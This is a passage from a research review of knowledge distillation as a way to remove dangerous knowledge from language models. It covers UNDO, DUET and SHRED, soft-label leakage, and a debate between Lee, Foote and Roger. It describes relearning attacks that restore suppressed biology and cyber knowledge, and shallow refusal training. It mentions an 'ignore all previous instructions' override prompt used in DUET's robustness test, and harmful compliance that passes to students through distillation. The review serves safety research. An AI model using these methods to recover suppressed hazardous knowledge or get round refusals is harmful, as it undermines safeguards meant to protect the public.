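Even without a ground-truth term, some facts can pass from the text to the student through the teacher's predictions. A manual might give a temperature in its introduction and repeat it two pages later. A teacher that processes the text normally will predict the second mention by copying the first, so its soft label will favor the right number. This requires no prior knowledge of the number, and an oracle could do it too. The student may learn only to copy, but it might also store the number. A teacher that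 outputs noise throughout the manual can't pass on the number this way.

### Teachers that refuse

Developers of chat models more often suppress dangerous knowledge by training the model to refuse. If the distillation text includes a 2,000-token chapter on growing a dangerous bacterium, a MaxEnt teacher that recognizes the subject gives a flat distribution at all 2,000 positions. A teacher trained to refuse predicts the chapter much as it did before its safety training, because the chapter contains no request for it to refuse. A fresh student would probably learn the bacteriology from this teacher almost as if it had no safeguards.

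Even in conversations, refusal training often changes mainly the first few words of a reply. If the distillation text contains a dangerous question followed by a full answer, the refusing teacher's probabilities may differ from the original model's only where the answer begins, while the remaining few hundred positions still carry the content. The design of *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), a method for making models refuse more reliably, accounts for this problem. The student receives a dangerous request disguised by an attack and writes a reply. A frozen copy of the same model sees the undisguised request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse it. The method then trains the student towards the copy's probabilities at every position of the student's unsafe reply, including those after it has begun to comply.

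The result would be different if the student learned only from replies that the teacher wrote itself. A refusal contains no facts about bacteria. The soft label at its first word may show that the teacher gave a small probability to complying, but not what it would have said next. Real teachers don't always refuse outright, however. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 dangerous prompts in ten languages. Another model classed 57% of the replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive matter carefully without becoming unsafe. A fresh student could learn whatever facts those boundary replies contained.

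Zhang and colleagues wanted to pass on the refusals themselves. They fine-tuned three open chat models on o1-mini's replies, using hard labels because OpenAI does not expose the model's full probabilities, and then tested them on 3,150 other dangerous prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these. Training on this safer model's replies made two of the three students less safe. Gemma 2 2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3 8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change that could easily be chance. When they removed the boundary cases from the training data, the training did less harm, and two of the students ended up safer than they had started.

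These students had already gone through pretraining and safety training, so their unsafe answers came from knowledge they had before distillation. The experiment shows that a student may not learn its teacher's refusals, but it does not show that o1-mini passed on anything dangerous. The decline may not be due to the teacher's refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks alone made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues consider catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites earlier learning, the most important cause. Their students also got worse at grade-school mathematics, by five to eight percentage points.

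Other evidence also suggests that refusal transfers poorly. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students, built on four different base models, became safer without picking up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. The method was designed to achieve this by limiting distillation to selected parts of the student's replies, but the result shows that students don't automatically copy all of a teacher's refusals. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) lists refusal boundaries among the properties in which students have differed from their teachers, and argues that matching headline scores can hide such losses.

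A willingness to do harm may pass to students more easily than knowledge does. *Imprinting* (2026) gave teachers a tendency to accept harmful requests and found that it could reach students through distillation data containing no refusals or harmful requests. Students in these experiments also started from trained models, so the results may not apply to fresh students.

This evidence suggests that a student distilled from a refusing teacher will probably learn the teacher's knowledge wherever the text touches on the subject, but may not learn its refusals. The student could then be more dangerous than its teacher, at least in conversation. This is a prediction, because none of these studies trained a fresh student from a refusing teacher on ordinary text.

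### Larger models

Lee and colleagues' fresh students were far smaller than the models that companies release. They also tested Gemma 2 2B, but there the student was a partly damaged copy of the teacher.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests distillation at seven billion parameters. The teacher comes from Deep Ignorance, a project that pretrained models on data filtered to remove dangerous biology. The student is Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model already trained on unfiltered text. The study distills the student on prompts from the WMDP biology texts and compares it with a version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU. It evaluates both on the benchmark's questions without showing them the four options, and scores the answer each model rates most likely for its length. This prevents a model from scoring well by spotting the least absurd option.

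Unlike in Unlearn-and-Distill, the teacher here is ignorant and the student is not fresh. The follow-up attack fine-tunes both models on grade-school mathematics problems for four epochs. This attack is much milder than relearning, and tests whether ordinary later training undoes the forgetting. An attacker with biology texts poses a harder test, and in *Beyond Forgetting* only samples related to the forget domain brought the knowledge back.

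Hidden knowledge could be less or more likely to reach a fresh student at larger scale. A company can search longer for an unlearning setting that suppresses the subject cleanly without affecting anything else. But a larger student trained on far more text can also match its teacher's probabilities more closely, including slight increases on correct answers that a student of 100 million parameters would miss.

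## Students that start from the teacher's own weights

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute. In Unlearn-and-Distill, these students needed as many updates as the models they replaced. Most developers instead start from trained weights. They may copy the teacher, take another model fine-tuned from the same base, or prune the teacher (delete its least useful weights) and distill the full model's outputs into what remains. The student then has to learn only what should change, which can take very little data. To make a model forget the Harry Potter books, which contain about 1.44 million tokens, *DUET* trained it on 2,233 tokens of questions.

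A student that starts from the teacher's own weights may already contain knowledge of the forget domain before distillation begins. That knowledge is still visible in a copy of the original model and hidden in a copy of the suppressed one. A related model pretrained on similar web text has also learned the subject, so it need not get any of that knowledge from the teacher. Traits can also pass between copies of one base model through unrelated data, but the knowledge already in the starting weights is a simpler problem.

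A student that starts as an exact copy of a suppressed teacher can't learn anything from it, because the gradient of the imitation term depends on the difference between the two models' probabilities, which is zero at every position. The student therefore keeps the suppressed knowledge. To get a different model, the developer has to change the outputs that the student copies or damage the student's weights before training. Many methods called distillation-based unlearning only change the outputs.

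### Changing the outputs

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, use the original model as both teacher and student. The teacher reads a passage that the model should forget, and the developer lowers the logit of the token that really comes next:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z - \gamma\, e_{x_t}\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for the original logits, $e_{x_t}$ is a vector with a one at the token to forget and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma$ is the amount subtracted from that token's logit. In the earlier example, "Paris", "Lyon" and "cheese" have logits of 6, 3 and 0. With $\gamma = 5$, "Paris" drops from 95% to 11%, "Lyon" rises from 5% to 84% and "cheese" rises from 0.2% to 4%. "Lyon" is still twenty times as likely as "cheese", because the subtraction changes only the logit for "Paris". The student therefore learns to avoid one answer while keeping related knowledge, including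 that the answer is a French city.

The student trains towards a fixed target, so training has an end point. Gradient ascent has none, and eventually makes the model collapse if it continues. Dong and colleagues use "robust" to mean this stability. They varied the learning rate, the strength, the size of the forget set and the number of successive unlearning requests, and the model remained usable throughout. On a 125-million-parameter model with $\gamma = 10$, a measure of how much memorized text the model reproduces fell from 0.202 to 0.019, and its average on six language-understanding benchmarks barely changed, but the quality of its generated text fell. None of these tests measures whether an attacker could recover the memorized passages.

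In *DUET*, the teacher is the original model, prompted to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student starts as the same model without the prompt and learns to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at the first token of the reply. The prompt changes the teacher's outputs little on unrelated questions, so the same loss also preserves the student's general knowledge.

The study tested robustness by adding a prompt that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answers to 500 questions about the books.

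| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the cancelling prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Teacher (original model with instruction) | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| Student | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The attack works on the teacher because only the instruction held the knowledge back. The student has no instruction to cancel, so the attack's failure is unsurprising. It shows that the refusal now comes from the student's weights, but not whether those weights also retain knowledge of the books. *DUET* acknowledges that it is difficult to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or merely refuses to reveal it. Its students also scored 29.4% on the biology questions of WMDP and 26.6% on the cyber questions, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. But RMU brought Llama-3.1-8B almost as low on the cyber questions, and fine-tuning then restored nearly everything.

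*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses a teacher made of the original model and two auxiliary models that adjust its logits as it generates text. To avoid running all three models, it fine-tunes the original on the forget set to reproduce their combined output. The student again starts from the weights of a model that contains knowledge of the subject.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that altered outputs can be enough. It reports that in a memorized passage, the model tends to give the lowest probability to names, dates and technical terms, and the highest to punctuation and common phrases. The method removes the correct token from the target only at the low-probability positions. At the others, the student keeps copying the original model, which protects its general ability without a separate retain set. On one benchmark, a score for repeating the passages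 to be forgotten fell from 1.000 to 0.113, about the same as the 0.119 of a model retrained without them.

Hu and colleagues also ran a relearning attack. The SHRED model's forget score rose by 0.15, three times the rise for the retrained model (0.05) but far less than for two of the usual methods, RMU (0.67) and negative preference optimization (0.47), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. These results may slightly overstate how well SHRED works, because some of its benchmarks use facts that the model learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

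The oracle-matching experiment gives reason to doubt that any choice of target will close the rest of the gap, since a student that matched the outputs of a teacher that didn't know Korean almost perfectly could still relearn Korean easily. Lee and colleagues also compared UNDIAL with other unlearning methods on Korean and arithmetic, and found that their own method, which damages the weights, kept the best balance between general ability and resistance to attack.

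### Damaging the weights first

That method is UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer first suppresses the forget domain with an ordinary unlearning method, then makes a damaged copy of the suppressed model, and finally trains the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. The damage follows a formula:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

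$\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the suppressed model's weights, and $N$ contains random numbers drawn by Xavier initialization, a standard way to set a new network's starting weights based on layer size. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ (0 to 1) sets how much of the old weights to discard, and the noise scale $\beta$ sets how large the random numbers are. The student is an exact copy of the suppressed model when $\alpha = 0$ and a newly initialized network when $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

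In most of the experiments $\beta$ was only 0.1, so the damage mainly shrank the weights. When $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.50 combined with a random number of 0.20 becomes 0.212, of which the noise contributes only 0.012. Lee and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the language task and found that $\alpha$ affected both robustness and the compute needed for repair much more than $\beta$ did. Noise helped noticeably only when $\alpha$ was as low as 0.1.

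The two-weight model from the oracle-matching discussion shows how shrinking can help. After suppression it had $a = 0$ and $b \approx 2.83$, and an attacker needed one step to bring its answer back to 2.4. Shrinking by $\alpha = 0.6$ leaves $a$ at zero and cuts $b$ to 1.13. The damaged model still answers 0 to everything, as its teacher does, so distillation doesn't change it. The same attack now takes six steps to get past 2.4. With $\alpha = 0.8$ it takes nine, while the model that never learned the answer needs sixteen.

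Shrinking a real network damages everything it can do, so the network needs repair. Distillation then has to rebuild the retain domain from the teacher's outputs, and nothing in those outputs trains the student to rebuild the forget domain. Lee and colleagues stopped training when the student reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain or had gone through the pretraining data once, whichever came first. This rule does not depend on performance in the forget domain. The compute a run needs therefore depends on the damage, and the developer does not choose it in advance.

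### What the damage costs and buys

To compare different amounts of damage, Lee and colleagues computed a robustness ratio from each model's performance $P$ on the forget domain after a relearning attack:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}{P_{\text{filter}} - P_{\text{unlearn}}}$$

$P_{\text{unlearn}}$ is measured on the suppressed model before any damage, and $P_{\text{filter}}$ on a model trained on filtered data. In an invented example, the suppressed model solves 80% of multiplication problems after the attack, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 65%. The ratio is $(65-80)/(50-80) = 0.5$, so UNDO has closed half of the gap. A ratio of 0 means the damage and repair achieved nothing, and a ratio of 1 means the model relearns no faster than one that never saw the subject.

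The ratio depends on how far apart the two reference models are. If the suppressed model had reached only 56% in the example, three points of random variation in the UNDO model's score would shift the ratio by half. The ratio also doesn't measure how much knowledge remains. A model that relearns halfway between the two references may have lost some facts completely or kept all of them in a weakened form.

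Lee and colleagues measured compute as the number of distillation steps divided by the number of steps needed to train the filtered model. This somewhat understates the compute, because each distillation step also runs the teacher. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60–80% of the compute. Closing half of the gap took about 30%. The developer has to label as little text as with Unlearn-and-Distill.

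On the language task, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, so no low-compute setting gave most of the protection, though even $\alpha = 0.2$ made relearning noticeably slower. In arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$, but the improvement then took less compute than on the language task. Repairing a model damaged at $\alpha = 0.6$ took around 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic.

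Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO at $\alpha = 0.6$ with two methods designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss, so that fine-tuning has less effect. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the forget domain. Both methods lost much of their effect as the attack grew from 40 to 500 steps, while UNDO stayed fairly close to the filtered model.

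### The test on Gemma 2 2B

For the test on hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues used MaxEnt or RMU to suppress Gemma 2 2B's ability to answer WMDP's biology or cyber questions, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$. They didn't have Google's pretraining text, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of educational web pages, Wikipedia and conversations written by other chat models. This is 0.015% of the size of the original corpus, and a run took about seven hours on one GPU.

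They attacked each model in seven ways, at several learning rates, and counted only the most successful attempt. The attacks varied in the mixture of text, the length of the passages, and whether they used documents or questions and answers. In some, they also shrank and slightly perturbed the weights before fine-tuning, which worked especially well against RepNoise. Relearning was slower after UNDO than after suppression alone, for both unlearning methods and both subjects.

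The student also lost general ability, scoring 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other robust methods reached a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance to attack, so the clear lead that UNDO had shown on Korean and arithmetic disappeared. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation. When they tried more damage, the same amount of text could not repair the model:

| α | MMLU after distillation |
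|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that worked well on the small models, Gemma did no better than guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with the full pretraining corpus and more compute could repair heavier damage. That seems likely, since the small models did recover with more data, but this experiment doesn't show how much data and compute a two-billion-parameter model would need.

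With $\beta = 0$, the damage also removes no information, because it multiplies every weight by 0.75 and dividing by 0.75 reverses it. In terms of the earlier bound, the starting weights contain as much information about the forbidden facts as before, so any real removal has to happen during distillation. None of the seven attacks scaled the weights back up. Doing so might not help an attacker after distillation has changed the weights, but it would be easy to test. Noise does destroy some information, though probably not much at $\beta = 0.1$.

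### Whether it is worth the price

Critics of UNDO think it uses too much compute for what it achieves. Half of the robustness takes around 30% of pretraining compute, when one might have hoped for near-perfect robustness at about 1%. A company willing to use that much compute may prefer to go further and distill the unlearned model into a fresh student, which gives stronger protection and avoids adding an unfamiliar step to a very expensive training run. At 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining, UNDO saves little compute, though it still saves labelling.

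Lee's team accepts that UNDO takes a lot of compute, but points out that developers previously had to choose between weak suppression and full retraining. The team uses the percentages to compare amounts of damage, not to forecast how much compute a large company would need. Its own distillation runs were surprisingly slow, taking about as long as pretraining. The team suspects this was partly because the temperature stayed at 1 and partly because the small models had received so little pretraining that retraining them seemed to need little compute. If distillation is normally much faster than pretraining, UNDO's share of the compute would fall accordingly.

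Lee and colleagues add that a company that already distills its models to save money could unlearn first at little extra cost. This supports unlearning before distillation more than it supports UNDO. Companies usually distill into a smaller model, but UNDO as tested needs a student the same size as the teacher because it starts from a damaged copy of the teacher. The team suggests damaging an existing smaller model instead, but that model would keep whatever it had learned in its own pretraining.

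The critics' case seems stronger for a company that can afford a full pretraining run. For such a company, a light version of UNDO makes more sense as a test of whether the unlearned teacher is good enough before the company pays to train a student from scratch. UNDO may also suit developers who cannot afford to pretrain, but the Gemma results suggest that their models would lose some general ability.

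### Damaging only some of the weights

UNDO damages every part of the network equally, then uses most of its compute to repair abilities nobody wanted to remove. Damaging only the weights that matter most for the forget domain could take much less compute. Lee's team expects this to work best for narrow knowledge such as individual facts, which interpretability researchers have often traced to particular parts of a network. A broad ability such as deception probably draws on many parts that also serve harmless purposes.

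Adding the noise in several rounds might also speed up distillation, but Lee's team found that a single round was faster for the same total damage and robustness. The team did not test this thoroughly.

Pruning is a natural way to remove weights selectively, and developers already use it to make models smaller. *PruneForget* (2026) combines pruning and unlearning in a single procedure for image classifiers. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, by removing one class at a time. In accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images, it came closer than rival methods to a model retrained without the class. A pruned classifier could match a retrained one on all three measures and still relearn the class faster if the weights that held the knowledge were not deleted.

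## What soft labels on harmless inputs reveal

A developer can leave the teacher unchanged and remove the forget domain from the text that a fresh student reads. This filtering works well for a model that learns only from text, such as an oracle. A distilled student also learns from the teacher's probabilities, which depend on everything the teacher knows, even when the text contains nothing dangerous.

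### The missing digit

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their teacher had learned from all 60,000 images in the MNIST training set. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's images and trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for the rest. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set.

Most of the student's 133 mistakes on threes came from its bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to that digit's logit whatever the image. The bias was much too low because the student's training set contained no threes. Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33. The student then recognized 98.6% of the threes, missing 14, while its errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. They chose the size of the correction by looking at the test results, so the 98.6% is slightly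 optimistic, but the student recognized 87% of the threes even without the correction.

The student learned about threes from the teacher's dark knowledge. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. At a temperature of 20, "3" would have half the probability of "2" in the first image's label, and "7" would have about a third. Over thousands of images, the student learns which strokes make a digit look more like a 3. A real 3 has all of those strokes. It also shares its curves with 2s, 5s and 8s, so the student could learn its shape by interpolating between digits it had seen.

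The student can learn from far fewer kinds of digit. When it was trained only on 7s and 8s, it got 47.3% of the test images wrong. A similar correction to the biases for those two digits reduced the error to 13.2%. A student that could recognize only 7s and 8s would have got about 80% wrong.

Hinton's teacher would have recognized any 3, and 3s were missing only from the student's training data. If someone had first trained the teacher to give "3" no probability on any image, its labels would have lost the information that taught the student to recognize 3s. The experiment therefore shows only that removing a subject from the student's data may not stop the student from learning it when the teacher's own knowledge has not been suppressed.

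### A secret data center

In an online discussion of the Unlearn-and-Distill paper by Lee and colleagues, second author Addie Foote gave a similar example for language models. In the example, a company has a public data center and a secret one. The developer removes every sentence that mentions the secret one, but the text still contains the harmless sentence "The company's data center is in Oslo." The teacher knows that the secret one is in Bergen.

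The table shows what the student might train on for the last word of that sentence. The towns and probabilities are invented, and each town counts as one token.

| Training target | Oslo | Bergen | Each of about 1,000 other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label from the text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft label from the ordinary teacher | 60% | 30% | 0.01% |
| Soft label from a fully unlearned teacher | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

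The hard label teaches the student only that the data center is in Oslo. The ordinary teacher's soft label also teaches it that Bergen is half as likely as Oslo and 3,000 times as likely as any other town. Training pushes the student strongly towards matching these probabilities. If the student gave Bergen the same probability as any other town and added the difference to Oslo, its forward KL at this word would be 2.16, about fifty times the penalty for ignoring the leak in the earlier multiplication example. Someone who asked the finished student the question ten times at temperature 1 would have a 97% chance of seeing "Bergen" at least once.

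The unlearned teacher gives Bergen about the same probability as any other town, so the student learns nothing about the secret. A weakly suppressed teacher might leave Bergen at 0.1%, which would still leak the secret, but more weakly.

Hard labels sampled from the ordinary teacher also leak, since about three in ten would be "Bergen". But then the word appears in the student's data, where a second filter could find it. A soft label can give "Bergen" a high probability without the word appearing anywhere in the text. Foote pointed out that a filter for such leaks cannot just check the teacher's top choice, which here is the harmless "Oslo".

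### Facts that nobody could work out

A 3 resembles other digits, so a student can partly infer what it looks like. Behrens and Zdeborová asked whether soft labels can also pass on facts that follow no pattern. They scattered points on a plane, gave each a random label from three classes, and trained a small network until it had memorized every label. They then trained a student on 60% of the points and tested it on the other 40%.

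A student trained only on the correct class labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, roughly what guessing gives, while one trained on the teacher's soft labels got about 50%. In a version with 20 classes and a larger network, the figures were 6% and 66%. All figures are averages over five runs.

Soft labels on harmless inputs can carry information about points held out from the student because the teacher fits all its training points with the same weights. To fit a held-out point, the teacher has to bend the boundaries between classes, which also changes its probabilities at other points. A student that reproduces those probabilities reproduces part of the bend.

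The modular addition experiment shows more clearly that the student learns what the teacher memorized. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which makes 12,769 possible pairs. The teacher, a single-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models), trained on 3,830 of them. Behrens and Zdeborová stopped its training at three points, producing two teachers that had mostly memorized their pairs and one that had learned the rule.

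At a temperature of 10, a student of the earliest teacher did better on pairs that only the teacher had seen than on pairs that neither had seen. With enough training pairs, it correctly answered all the pairs that only the teacher had seen. On the pairs that neither had seen, it did no better than its teacher, even after training five times as long. The student can't have got the teacher's pairs right by learning to add, because then it would have got the others right too.

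At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are nearly hard, students with enough data learned the rule even when their teachers had not. High-temperature labels therefore passed on the teacher's failure to learn the rule as well as what it had memorized. Passing on gaps in knowledge is useful to a developer who distills an unlearned teacher, but passing on memorized data is a problem for one who relies on filtering.

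### When the labels give away the teacher's weights

The simplest case Behrens and Zdeborová studied is logistic regression with two classes. The model multiplies each of its $d$ input numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit, whose sign decides the class. A hard label therefore reveals only the logit's sign, whereas a soft label reveals its exact value.

Suppose a teacher has two input features with weights 2 and −3. Its logit is 2 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for (1, 1). These logits give the student two equations, which determine both weights and therefore the teacher's answer on an unseen input such as (2, 1), whose logit is 1. Hard labels would give the student only the signs of the first two logits. Weights of 1 and −3 produce the same signs but put (2, 1) in the other class.

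In general the student needs $d$ labelled inputs to find $d$ weights. If the teacher has memorized $n$ random items and the student sees a fraction $\rho$ of them, it can find the weights when $\rho n \ge d$. There is also an upper limit, because a theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a large model of this kind can memorize at most about $2d$ random items. The student can therefore recover everything the teacher memorized when

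$$\frac{1}{\rho} \;\le\; \frac{n}{d} \;\le\; 2$$

Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with 1,600 weights and students that saw 80% of the items. The formula gives a lower limit of 1.25 memorized items per weight, or about 2,000 items, 400 of which the student never saw. In the experiment, students got at least 99% of the held-out items right once the ratio reached about 1.26. Below the limit, the student could not find all the weights but could still do somewhat better than chance. If the student sees less than half of the items, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, so full recovery of a memorized list is impossible in this two-class model.

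With more classes, each soft label contains more numbers. In tests with up to 50 classes, the number of items the teacher could memorize grew almost in proportion to the number of classes, while the number of inputs the student needed hardly grew, so a smaller share of the list was enough. *Subclass Distillation* (2020) found a similar benefit from more detailed labels in an ordinary task, telling the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Students had an error rate of 1.23% with standard distillation and 0.93% when the teacher's outputs divided the two groups into ten subclasses.

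A student trained by gradient descent may match its teacher on the training text and differ from it elsewhere. Each of a language model's soft labels has an entry for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 256,000, and a distillation run uses billions of labels. If each entry counts as one equation, there are far more than enough equations to determine a small model's weights. But a deep network's equations are not linear, and gradient descent does not solve them directly.

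Behrens and Zdeborová found signs that memorized items can leak through soft labels for other items in networks with one hidden layer. A student could either memorize the soft labels or learn to match the teacher on every possible input, and either way it got some of the held-out items right. In one run, the teacher had memorized 100,000 items and the student saw 65% of them. The student's accuracy stayed at a partial level, then jumped to 100% on both seen and unseen items. Testing the student before the jump would have shown only a partial leak.

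The tests also included students of different sizes. Among students that recovered only part of the list, those smaller than the teacher tended to recover more. Compressing a model into a smaller one therefore gave no protection in these tests.

Temperature had a strong effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 10 made students learn faster from less data and pick up more of what the teacher had memorized, although at extremely high temperatures every label becomes uniform and contains no information. A token with a thousandth of the top token's probability at temperature 1 has about a quarter of the top token's probability at temperature 5. A developer who raised the temperature to save compute would probably increase the leakage from an intact teacher.

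### Deleting entries from the labels

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested which parts of a soft label the student needs. They used networks with 500 hidden units and 100 classes, and let the students see 70% of the memorized list.

In one test, the student's data contained no examples of one class, but the labels of all the other examples kept that class's entry. This was the missing-digit experiment with random data, and the result was similar. The student still recognized most held-out members of the class. In the opposite test, the data included examples of the class, but its entry was set to zero in the labels of all the others. The student did badly on held-out members of that class and almost normally on the rest.

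So the information about a class in the teacher's labels on other inputs mattered more than whether the student saw examples of that class. This favours changing the teacher's outputs over filtering the text. But deleting one entry out of 100 is much easier than deleting a subject like virology, which has no entry of its own and shares most of its vocabulary with harmless medical text.

In a third test, they set the smallest entries in each label to zero. Zeroing a single entry prevented a student from matching the teacher perfectly when it otherwise would have, and zeroing more entries lowered its accuracy further. However, zeroing an entry not only hides it but also trains the student to treat that class as impossible, so part of the damage may come from false information.

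Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of passing on only a label's largest entries may prevent this kind of leakage. It might stop faint leaks, but it would not stop the leak about the data center, because "Bergen" has the second-highest probability in the label.

### Leaks in language models

To see whether language models behave in the same way, Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. They then trained students on this teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences, at a temperature of 20.

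| Share of the list the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The student that saw only 1,200 sequences got about 1,000 of the other 4,800 right, or about 21%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. No student recovered the whole list in any of the several settings Behrens and Zdeborová tried. Their 2025 preprint has a placeholder where the teacher's own accuracy should be, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the teacher.

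The teacher and students all started from pretrained GPT-2 weights. Those weights contained nothing about the random classes, so the students must have learned the held-out classes from the soft labels. But sharing the same starting weights may have made it easier for the students to match the teacher, and the same test could show less leakage with students that started from different weights.

Memorized facts can also leak through the teacher's internal representations. In *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, Behrens (2025) found that students recovered some held-out items when they trained to match similarities between the teacher's representations of the inputs. In a version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Behrens and Zdeborová add that such leaks raise privacy concerns, since a teacher may have memorized personal data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had already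 tested distillation as a privacy measure in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They designed attacks that guess whether a particular record was in the training data, which is a weaker kind of leak than recovering the record's contents, and found that distillation alone gives only limited protection.

*Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination* (Luo et al., 2026) provides evidence on the other side. Luo and colleagues tested whether students get unfairly high scores when their teachers have seen a benchmark's test questions. On classification tasks, distillation mostly removed this advantage. But when they took two benchmarks with almost no leakage and made the test questions less similar to the training data, leakage increased. This is likely because a student can answer familiar questions without help, so the teacher's memory of the test matters only for unfamiliar ones. When the goal is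 to remove dangerous knowledge, the questions are unfamiliar too, because a student with no training on the subject cannot answer them from its own data.

These experiments mostly used lists of random facts, which test memory most clearly but are very unlike ordinary text. A teacher that has memorized random numbers must spread them over all its weights, whereas a pretrained model's knowledge of pathogens might hardly affect its predictions on a cookbook's text. But students can learn a lot even from unrelated inputs. In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020), a student whose teacher was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs reached 75.87% accuracy after seeing only pictures of digits and celebrities.

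### Filtering the text and keeping the teacher

Lee and colleagues tried filtering without unlearning in two preliminary experiments, leaving the teacher intact and removing the forget domain from the distillation text. They reported the experiments without figures in the same online discussion.

Filtering worked in the language setting but failed in the TinyStories setting, where the student still did well on the forget domain. Foote's explanation is that the forget and retain text were very similar in the children's stories, so the student could learn the forget domain from the teacher's predictions on the retain text alone, whereas English and Korean text are extremely different. She expects the success of filtering to depend on how similar the two kinds of text are.

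If she is right, filtering the text would be a poor safeguard for many dangerous subjects. A paragraph about growing a harmless virus for a vaccine may continue with almost the same words as one about growing a dangerous virus, so the teacher's probabilities on the first could reflect what it learned about the second. Nobody has tested this on biology, and two informal experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

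Applying unlearning to the TinyStories teacher before distillation worked somewhat better. Its student recovered the ability to write about trees only after a relearning attack, whereas the filtered student seems to have had it from the start.

### Whether unlearning is only a filter

In the discussion, a critic whom Bruce Lee addresses as Fabien (almost certainly Fabien Roger, co-author of the test with unrelated facts) doubted that unlearning a teacher differs much from filtering its text. He argued that a model unlearned with RMU behaves roughly as if it contained a hidden classifier. The model outputs noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. Distilling such a model would then amount to filtering the text with that classifier.

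On this view, the main benefit of Unlearn-and-Distill is that one model classifies and labels at the same time, which Roger thought might halve the compute. He suggested that a small classifier attached to the original teacher could do the same job by reusing the teacher's intermediate calculations.

Lee replied that filtering and unlearning identify harmful content at different times. To filter, a developer has to predict which documents will give a model a dangerous ability, and such abilities can come from combinations of harmless facts. With unlearning, the developer can test the finished model, suppress any dangerous abilities it shows, and repeat until the result is satisfactory. Lee added that unlearning also requires much less labelling.

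Roger's answer on labelling seems right. A developer could label a few documents, train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest, which takes no more human work than unlearning. He also questioned how much a developer learns by checking an unlearned model. A model that no longer helps build a weapon may still predict normally on a document about the weapon. To find out, the developer has to check the model's outputs on the pretraining text, and that check is about as informative as checking what a classifier flags.

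Foote objected that the student trains on the teacher's predictions, which can leak knowledge even on harmless text, and gave the data center example. She compared unlearning followed by distillation with filtering followed by ordinary pretraining, because in both cases the student never trains on predictions from a model that still shows the knowledge.

Roger accepted the point in principle but doubted that it applied to RMU. He expected an RMU model's probabilities on harmless text to be almost the same as the original's, with a tiny KL divergence, so the unlearned model would leak whatever the original leaked on such text. He was only about 60% confident. Foote thought he was probably right about noise on harmful text, but considered the small differences on harmless text important. Her team had not tested this.

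Roger and Foote disagree about the data center example. If Roger is right, an RMU teacher treats the sentence about Oslo as harmless and still gives Bergen a 30% probability. If Foote is right, unlearning also lowers Bergen's probability in this sentence. The example supports unlearning only if suppression extends to sentences like this one, which the developer would never have labelled as part of the forget domain.

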